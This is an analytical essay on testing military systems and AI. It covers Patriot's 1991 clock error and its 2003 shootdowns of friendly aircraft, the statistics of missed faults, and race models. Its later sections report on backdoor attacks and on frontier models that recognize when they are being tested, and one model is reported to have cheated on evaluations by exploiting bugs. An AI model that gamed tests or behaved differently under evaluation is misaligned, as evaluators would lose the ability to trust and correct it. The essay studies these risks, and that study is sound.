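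The hurry is less obvious in 2003. The Patriot had been in service since January 1984, and it was largely mature in its main job, missile defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. These missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but the board still judged the missile defense a substantial success.

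But the way the Army used Patriot was much less mature. Between the wars, the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode while giving crews less training. Some equipment was also new, including the PAC-3 interceptor, which made two of the nine kills, according to the Arms Control Association. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* credits most of the others to the older PAC-2. The battery that shot down the British jet was operating before its communications equipment had arrived from the United States.

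### How the clock error grew

Patriot's computer kept time by counting tenths of a second from the moment it started. To turn the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 goes on forever (0.0001100110011...), just as one third does in decimal. The computer held numbers in 24 bits, so it had to cut off the remaining digits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095.

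Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that this error is only about one part in a million. But it accumulated with every tick of the clock. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095367, or 0.3433 seconds.

A third of a second matters because of how the radar follows a target. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only signals from a small window around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the window, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system loses the target. GAO calculated how far the window would move:

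| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure implies a Scud moving at about 2,000 meters per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 meters. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50% of its size, after about 20 hours, and by 100 hours it had shifted by about 250%.

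Skeel noticed that this does not fully explain the failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the software had shortened the recorded times of both pulses by the same tiny fraction, the errors would have almost cancelled. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second. A Scud travels two millimeters in that time.

According to Skeel, one of the wartime updates added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The software then subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, so the full error of a third of a second remained. Skeel cites only "further inquiries" as his source, and GAO does not mention this explanation. If he is right, one of the Army's rapid updates made a harmless rounding error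 dangerous.

### Why the finished patch came too late

Field use exposed the fault, and the Army corrected it quickly. On February 11, 1991, the project office received Israeli data showing that the window had moved by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for that long. They confirmed the loss of accuracy anyway, wrote a correction and released it on February 16.

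The new software took ten more days to reach Dhahran, the Saudi city where the barracks stood, and arrived on February 26, the day after the Scud hit. Officials blamed the delay on the time it took to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

Even without the software fix, crews could have limited the shift by restarting the computer, which set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Three evenly spaced restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 20% and put the battery out of action for less than five minutes in total. On February 21 the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not define "very long" because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

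They had not worked out how long that was, although they could easily have done so from the Israeli data. If the window moves 20% in eight hours, it will move 50% in 20 hours. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and it never fired.

The Army was also lucky to have the data. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. The Israelis did use them, and without their data the project office might not have known about the fault until after the barracks was hit.

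A test could have found the problem with less harm. Tracking failed after about 20 hours whether or not an enemy was present, so running the system continuously for a day and then simulating a Scud attack would have been enough. The Army could have done this without delaying the deployment, since it had several months between sending the first batteries and the start of the war. It did run an endurance test, but only afterward. It is less certain that anyone would have thought of this test in time, because officials kept assuming short runs even after seeing Israeli data from a long one.

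The fault also may not account for all 28 deaths. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds, so Alpha Battery might have missed even if it had fired.

### What the Army learned from 1991

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse with one another.

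Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it. But a ballistic missile attack is too fast and complex for people to control each step of the response. In 1991 crews turned on the automatic mode to engage Scuds.

Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the Patriot's results after the war. He had heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot had shot one down. An air-defense system that gets through a war without hitting a friendly aircraft only by luck looks as safe as one that is safe. The Army came to trust the automatic mode, cut individual and crew training, and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

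Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about these risks but could not persuade anyone. A senior investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He did not publish a version until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original warning was.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix this in later upgrades, and the test findings did not reach operators' training or procedures. The designers had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

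### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the crew came to fire.

The Tornado had just begun to descend, and its flight path matched the profile that Patriot's computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The profile was very broad because it covered the many such missiles available worldwide, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

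The battery then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still in transit. They reached their headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide according to the British inquiry, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft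 as its path changed.

American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it listed seven other contributing factors, including the missile profile, crew training and the routes planners gave returning aircraft. Repairing the Tornado's IFF alone would have left Patriot liable to misidentify other aircraft whose IFF failed.

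### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, some commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Their units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On April 2, eleven days later, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command center mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's slightly different account, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track.

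The officer in charge at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

Central Command gave a different account in its summary. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it stated that the command center "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that the staff did intend to fire. If so, the standby rule worked as planned, and the officer's mistake was believing that the missile was real.

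The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. Hawley believes it searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

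The people using the system had already noticed the danger. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns. In a news article preserved in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a reporter who traveled with a Patriot battery, recalled operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. Early use had exposed the fault, as supporters of fast fielding would expect, but nobody fixed it before it killed someone.

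If Hawley is right about the order, the standby rule also helped cause the second shootdown. The rule was a sensible precaution, but it gave an ordinary instruction a new and dangerous meaning, and commanders had at most eleven days to teach that meaning. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes the rule's later replacement, a control called Weapon Safe. It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so preparing a launcher can no longer fire it by accident.

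The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by taking away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Every shot now needed specific permission, which can take longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so Patriot was in effect out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody died as a result, but the decision shows that discovering a serious fault in combat can remove a weapon when troops most need it.

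### Trust in the machine

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in 2003, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is a fratricide rate (the share of engagements that mistakenly targeted their own or allied forces) of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate per flight was much lower, at roughly one shootdown in every 20,000.

The Defense Science Board explained that mistakes were likely because there were so many flights. With 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units in the field, the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. No test range could fly that many sorties past a Patriot, which is a good reason to value field experience.

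But the board also found that a major weakness was already known. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that Patriot could not reliably share data with other air-defense systems, which could leave a battery with only its own radar data.

Its third finding concerned how crews used Patriot, which operated largely automatically. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the crews faced nine missiles and more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The Army had nevertheless trained them to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement.

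The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a common example of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The computer labeled the aircraft a missile. A more skeptical crew might have asked headquarters whether any friendly aircraft were due back, or waited a few seconds to see whether the track changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the missile had been real, waiting could also have gotten the crew killed.

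Hawley therefore puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Without good communications, the crew had few ways to check the computer's output, so their bias is hard to separate from a simple lack of information. He argues that an automated weapon supervised by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Better training would help only to a limited extent, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is almost always right. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In that minute, an operator has to work out what is happening, remember how the software makes decisions, and find a reason to overrule it.

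### Faults that survived both wars

The Army rewrote Patriot's software to correct the problems of 2003 and then held an operational test. Hawley, whose team evaluated the crews' performance, reports that mistakes like those of 2003 were still far too common. He also reports enormous pressure to approve the software anyway, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later.

He also found a gap in the rules for following up on test results. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to submit a plan for fixing it, and an independent evaluator checked the progress. When a test revealed poor training, the evaluator believed he could only notify the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. Testers also rewrote some test events because the crews were too poorly prepared to handle them. An AI program could have the same problem if its developers must fix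 faults in the model but nobody has to correct poor training among its users.

Later tests also revealed problems. *Not by widgets alone* quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, who concluded from the most recent test that Patriot needed operators with more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He credited the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and teaching crews to question its classifications, but thought training was still too short.

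Hawley has a professional interest in showing that human factors matter, but he is just as critical of his own field, which reviewed Patriot over 20 years without ever discussing the loss of effective human control or the need for more expert operators. The Defense Science Board, whose members mostly came from engineering and the military, reached similar conclusions about the automation and the crews.

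### What carries over to AI systems that change monthly

The Patriot cases do not support replacing tests with field use. In 1991, field use revealed a fault that a one-day test could also have revealed, and the correction arrived a day too late. In 2003, tests and exercises had already revealed the main weaknesses, which remained unfixed after years of further use. Finding faults sooner has limited value when an organization is failing to fix the ones it knows about.

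Monthly updates would make it harder for crews to gain experience. Hawley argues that crews should build trust in an automated system over time, by learning when it is reliable and when it needs extra scrutiny. Patriot changed gradually over about 20 years, and its crews still failed to keep up with the changes.

Unplanned use is a danger with advanced AI too. Patriot's clock error became deadly because crews ran the system for much longer than its designers had expected. General-purpose AI models are even more likely to be used for jobs nobody tested them on, because they can attempt almost anything. Someone would have to keep checking whether units use the models in the ways testers assumed. The Patriot project office did not do this in 1991, even when it had the data.

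The delay in delivering the patch is less relevant to advanced AI. A military can send new software in minutes to any unit with a good network connection, so a ten-day wait for transport should be much rarer. But a faulty update would also reach all those units at once. If Skeel is right about the clock, or Hawley about the launchers, a hasty fix helped cause at least one of these two accidents, so faster delivery without testing could do harm as well as good.

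The clock error was also unusually easy to understand. It grew in proportion to the running time, so anyone could calculate when Patriot would fail, and GAO's auditors could check the correction with arithmetic. An AI model's errors rarely follow such a simple rule, so people can rarely check a correction that way.

Patriot's failures were also obvious. The Army knew within hours that a Scud had hit the barracks, whereas a mistake by AI software that ranks targets may never be discovered. Logs are much easier to keep than they were in 1991, but a log of recommendations does not show which ones were wrong unless someone investigates the results.

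Neither accident involved a system that learned from data or pursued its own aim. If Hawley's account is correct, the F/A-18 shootdown was a brief loss of control, because the officer did not expect his order to launch a missile. But Patriot was following its designers' rules, so the case is not evidence about misaligned AI.

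## How much shorter testing raises the odds of failure in combat

Any test that ran a Patriot battery for a full day would have revealed its clock error. Most faults are harder to catch because they appear only some of the time, so a test can miss them by chance. A short formula gives the odds of missing one.

Suppose a drone's software has a fault that crashes it on 1% of flights. One test flight has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and two flights have a 99% × 99% chance of both missing it. In general, if each trial triggers a fault with probability p, the chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the drone, that chance is about 5% after 300 flights, 37% after 100 and 74% after 30. Cutting the test from 300 flights to 100 makes testers more than seven times as likely to miss the fault.

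The formula depends on four assumptions. The probability p stays the same from trial to trial. The trials are independent, so they do not all share the same weather or the same mistake by the test crew. Conditions that trigger the fault come up as often in the test as in combat. And testers recognize a failure when they see one.

How much a cut matters depends on how often the fault appears:

| Fault appears in | Missed after 30 trials | Missed after 100 trials | Missed after 300 trials | Average failures in 1,000 combat uses |
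|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial in 10 | 4% | 0.003% | about 0% | 100 |
| 1 trial in 100 | 74% | 37% | 5% | 10 |
| 1 trial in 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 1 |
| 1 trial in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 0.1 |

Cutting a test from 300 trials to 100 makes almost no difference for the most common faults, which either test would catch, or for the rarest, which either test would probably miss. The cut matters most for faults in between. The shorter test is 32 percentage points more likely to miss a fault that appears once in 100 trials, and such a fault would cause about ten failures in every 1,000 uses.

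### What a clean test proves

Testers do not know the failure rate, p, in advance. If they see no failures in n trials, they can estimate how high p could plausibly be by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p. The result is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After 100 trials the limit is 3%, and after 30 it is about 10%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but testers cannot conclude that from these trials alone.

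These limits allow many errors when a system is used often in combat. US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help generate about 1,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, a targeting model that had passed 300 trials without a serious error could still make ten serious errors a day, and one that had passed only 30 could make about 100.

Some deadly faults are too rare for any practical test to catch. In 2003, Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. A test with 300 friendly flights would have had about a 1.5% chance of producing such a mistake. To show that the rate was lower than one in 20,000, testers would have needed 60,000 flights without a mistake.

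In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an assessor who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing. They calculate that the program has an even chance of running that long again before its first failure. After a thousand hours of testing without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand hours in use without failing, and only a 10% chance of running 9,000.

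Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system held to the strictest civilian standards, which may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing ten copies around the clock would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. Most weapons don't need to be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that militaries often accept lower safety standards than civilian industries because troops also need protection from the enemy, which tends to require complicated technology.

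Measurement can still be useful despite these limits. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defense laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Why the real odds can be worse

The formula fails when testers never try the conditions that trigger a fault. If a fault appears only below freezing and every test takes place in warm weather, p is zero in the test, and 3,000 trials are no more likely than 30 to reveal it. The V-22's unflown descents left such a gap. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives freezing weather as an example of a condition that may be missing from a model's training data, and warns that AI models cannot reliably tell when they are outside familiar conditions. Conditions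 can also change after a successful test, as dirt builds up on a sensor or someone updates the sensor's software.

A second problem is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose 1,000 trucks each have a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of one another. About ten will break down each day, and a commander can plan for that. Now suppose 1,000 drones run a model that fails in dust storms, which occur on 1% of days. On most days none of them fail, but in a dust storm they all do. The average is still ten failures a day, but the commander may lose the whole fleet in the middle of a battle.

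Shared faults also make a test seem to provide more evidence than it does. If testers fly 300 of these drones on one clear afternoon, they have tried only one kind of weather and learned nothing about how the drones handle dust. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method for calculating how much doubts about whether tests are independent should lower an assessor's confidence.

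Buying models from several vendors may not solve this. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some problems are hard, and different programmers get them wrong in the same places. If two AI models each make a serious error 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If they have learned the same mistakes from similar data, both could be wrong as often as once in 100 cases.

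Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) reports that a model's performance can change significantly with every update, and that retraining calls for regression testing to check that what used to work still does. Suppose a military receives a new model every month and runs 30 trials on each without a failure. If the model had never changed, the 360 trials from a year of testing would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.8%. But if none of the old evidence applies to the latest version, the limit is still about 10%.

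In practice, some of the evidence about an old system usually carries over to its replacement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that lets assessors count the old system's record when they have reason to believe the replacement is no worse. It is easier to argue that a small correction to conventional code made it no worse than to argue the same for a retrained model, whose developers may not know everything that changed. Even a small correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how bad that fault might be. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

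Finally, an enemy does not choose conditions at random. A fault that appears once in a million ordinary cases will almost certainly escape testing. It would hardly matter if nobody were looking for it, but an enemy who discovers the trigger can cause the fault every time. In one experiment, small changes to stop signs caused a vision system to read them as speed-limit signs. In a backdoor attack, an enemy corrupts a model's training data so that the model works normally until it encounters a secret trigger. The National Academies consider it impossible in practice to test for every trigger, and recommend monitoring for failing performance during use. The formula would also fail for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

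### What can justify a shorter test

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because testers usually know something about a system before they start. Suppose engineers think a new design has a 50% chance of containing the 1% fault. After 300 clean trials, that chance falls to 4.7%. If they are instead making a small change to a proven design and put the initial chance at only 5%, it falls to 3.7% after 30 clean trials. On these assumptions, the proven design needs less than a tenth as much testing to reach the same confidence.

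The 5% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects. For that assessor, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need 18 successes in a row to reach 95%, and a company whose last four models all proved sound would reach 83%. Assessors can also use other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, but Littlewood and Strigini think that strong claims for a development method are rarely supported by much data.

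Assessors who disagree about the starting probability can calculate a worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find which of a collection of possible starting beliefs gives the lowest chance that the system will operate without failure in the future. This protects against wishful thinking, although the result still depends on which beliefs the assessor includes.

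Testing also improves a system because engineers fix the faults they find, a process called reliability growth. Common faults tend to show up first, so early testing brings the biggest gains. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control program whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures and fixes to 1,054 after 130. Testers had completed less than 9% of the total running time when they reached the 40th failure. If they had stopped there, they would have delivered a program that failed nearly four times as often as it did after 130 fixes.

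This is a good argument for cutting the end of a test rather than the beginning, at least for equipment that can safely fail now and then. The argument is weak for very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once every 5,000 years of running time. They also report that some large systems stop improving because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good.

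Staged release can limit the damage from faults that testing misses. Suppose a military fields 1,000 drones that each fly once a day, and 1% of flights end in a crash. If engineers need ten days to identify and fix the cause, the military loses about 100 drones. If it fields only 50 drones for the first ten days, it loses about five, and the chance of seeing no crash is under 1%. The other 950 drones arrive ten days later, plus any further time the repair takes. The National Academies favor this kind of learning from use, with rapid updates based on feedback from operators. But staged release works only when failures are visible, the first units face typical conditions, and a few failures are tolerable.

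### A break-even rule

A commander deciding whether to shorten a test can compare two quantities. Fielding early makes sense if

value of the months gained > added probability of failure × loss from a failure.

Both sides of the rule must be in the same unit, such as lives. The relevant probability is the increase caused by shortening the test, because even the full test would miss some faults. The rule also assumes that engineers would have fixed any faults the extra trials revealed.

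The numbers in this example are invented. Cutting the test of a cheap reconnaissance drone from 300 flights to 100 brings it into service two months sooner. The drone saves four soldiers' lives a month, so fielding it early saves eight. Engineers think there is a 50% chance that it has a fault that appears on 1% of flights. The cut makes testers 32 percentage points more likely to miss such a fault, which adds 16 points to the probability of fielding a faulty drone. If drones with the fault fly 1,000 missions before anyone fixes it, ten missions will fail. If one failure in five kills a soldier, two soldiers will die.

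The expected loss from the cut is therefore 16% of two lives, or about a third of a life, compared with eight lives saved. The commander should field the drone early unless the fault would kill more than 50 people. If the same drone carried a bomb and chose its own targets, and each failure killed ten people, the ten failures would kill 100. The expected loss would then be 16 lives, and it would be better to finish the test.

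Another example, also with invented numbers, is an AI model that interprets sensor data for a system linked to nuclear warning. Shortening the test brings the model into service six months early, and each of those months saves 100 lives, for a total of 600. A nuclear war started by a false alarm would kill 100 million people. Early fielding therefore saves lives on average only if it raises the probability of such a war by less than six in a million.

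Testers could hardly confirm an error rate that low. Even if the model had to interpret only one ambiguous event in its whole time in service, they would need 500,000 error-free trials to show that its error rate was below six in a million. Simulation may make this more feasible, since 500,000 trials at a tenth of a second each take about 14 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could show a very slow system to be extremely reliable if they could test it much faster than real time. But they add that someone has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. The simulated events would also have to resemble real ones, including the strange coincidences that cause false alarms.

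Other safeguards lower the standard the model has to meet. If officers and separate sensors would stop 999 out of every 1,000 false alarms before they led to war, the limit on the model's own error rate rises to 0.6%, and 500 error-free trials would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems this way, so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. They cite British guidance for nuclear power plants, under which safety analysts never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. But officers who have learned to trust the model, as the Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system, may stop far fewer than 999 false alarms in 1,000.

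The old warning system might also start a war by mistake, which could be a reason to field the new model early. If the new model removed a one-in-a-million chance of accidental war each month, six months of earlier service would save another 600 lives on average, and the limit would double to 12 in a million. A large enough improvement would justify fielding the model early. But the military would need good evidence that the model was safer than the old system, and much of that evidence would have to come from testing.

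People have to choose the numbers that go into the rule, and officials who want a particular answer can choose convenient ones. The rule is still useful because people using it have to say which number they disagree about. Their estimates would have to differ enormously to change the answer for the cheap drone, but a tiny difference in one probability is enough to change it for nuclear warning.

### When rivals are also in a hurry

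The break-even rule treats the value of a month as fixed, but part of that value may come from getting ahead of a rival who is doing the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak technology by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

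Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

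With two teams, μ = 1 and hostility e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, it falls to zero. Surprisingly, if two teams with e = 1 know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

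In the model, there is one race with one winner, fewer precautions always bring more speed, and everyone suffers equally from a disaster. In military fielding, the harm is often unequal. When Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, the coalition lost its own airmen while Iraq was unharmed. A military that suffers most of the harm from its own accidents has a strong reason to test, even during a race. The model fits nuclear warning better, because a war started by mistake would devastate both sides.

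Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives the teams no chance to respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the shared risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back when they get too far ahead of safety research instead of racing all-out. In between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy has the opposite effect. Rival militaries watch each other for years, so the newer model fits them better in that respect, but they also hide their best systems.

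Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a "hurdle" for AI companies in a race, which is the reduction in danger that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of AI development, while a shared rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. At the racing speed, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083, and the companies still would not slow down. The ordinary cost of waiting and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger would justify a hurdle of just 0.0075. The contest for first place accounts for the rest of the hurdle. Gan took several inputs from a scenario, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and he calls the model illustrative.

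A military using the break-even rule can therefore overestimate what it gains from fielding early. Suppose half the value of the drone's two months came from having it before the enemy had something similar. If the enemy also cuts its tests and fields two months early, that half disappears, but both sides still have the extra faults. The cheap drone would still pass, with four lives saved against a third of a life lost, but a system with a narrower margin might not.

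There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move and an unsafe one that was faster and paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In analyses they had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. The players were not officers and risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a defense ministry would act.

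## Whether tests would catch an AI system that misbehaves

The formula for missed faults assumes that a system fails as often in testing as in use. The assumption was safe for Patriot's clock, which would have drifted just as fast on a test range as it did in Saudi Arabia. It is less safe for a frontier model, which may recognize a test and change its behavior. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a long test may be no more likely than a short one to reveal how it behaves in use.

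Human crews have a similar weakness, as the Navy's predictable tests of Aegis showed. Testers can keep the test schedule secret from a crew, but hiding a test from a model is harder because they have to invent the model's whole surroundings, and a capable model may detect their mistakes.

### How often models recognize a test

Testers usually look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, Astra's notes showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a lower reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had reached 27.7% at the lower setting. Apollo saw little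 misbehavior, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment because the model showed so much awareness and the testing time was so short.

Awareness can also grow during training. It rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run that Apollo and OpenAI reported in September 2025.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise fails at a constant rate. If it passes 300 trials without a failure but recognizes half of them as tests, only the other 150 count, so testers can rule out failure rates above 2% instead of 1%. They could make up for that with more trials, but a model may recognize some kinds of trial much more easily than others. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 40–50% of Apollo's scenarios that gave it chances to deceive people, compared with 9.6% of the ordinary coding tasks that OpenAI replayed.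 If a model recognizes almost every trial in which it could do serious harm, extra trials won't help.

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tried to check this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that represents awareness of a test. According to results quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while most other results barely changed. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic offered another explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, the model would be just as suspicious in real use.

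A model can also make the opposite error and mistake real work for a test. OpenAI warns that a model may behave carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. This could be a particular problem for militaries, which try to make exercises resemble operations as closely as possible. A planning model that mistook live orders for an exercise might not treat the consequences as real.

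### When a model cheats

Some models make test results unreliable by cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way.

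The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

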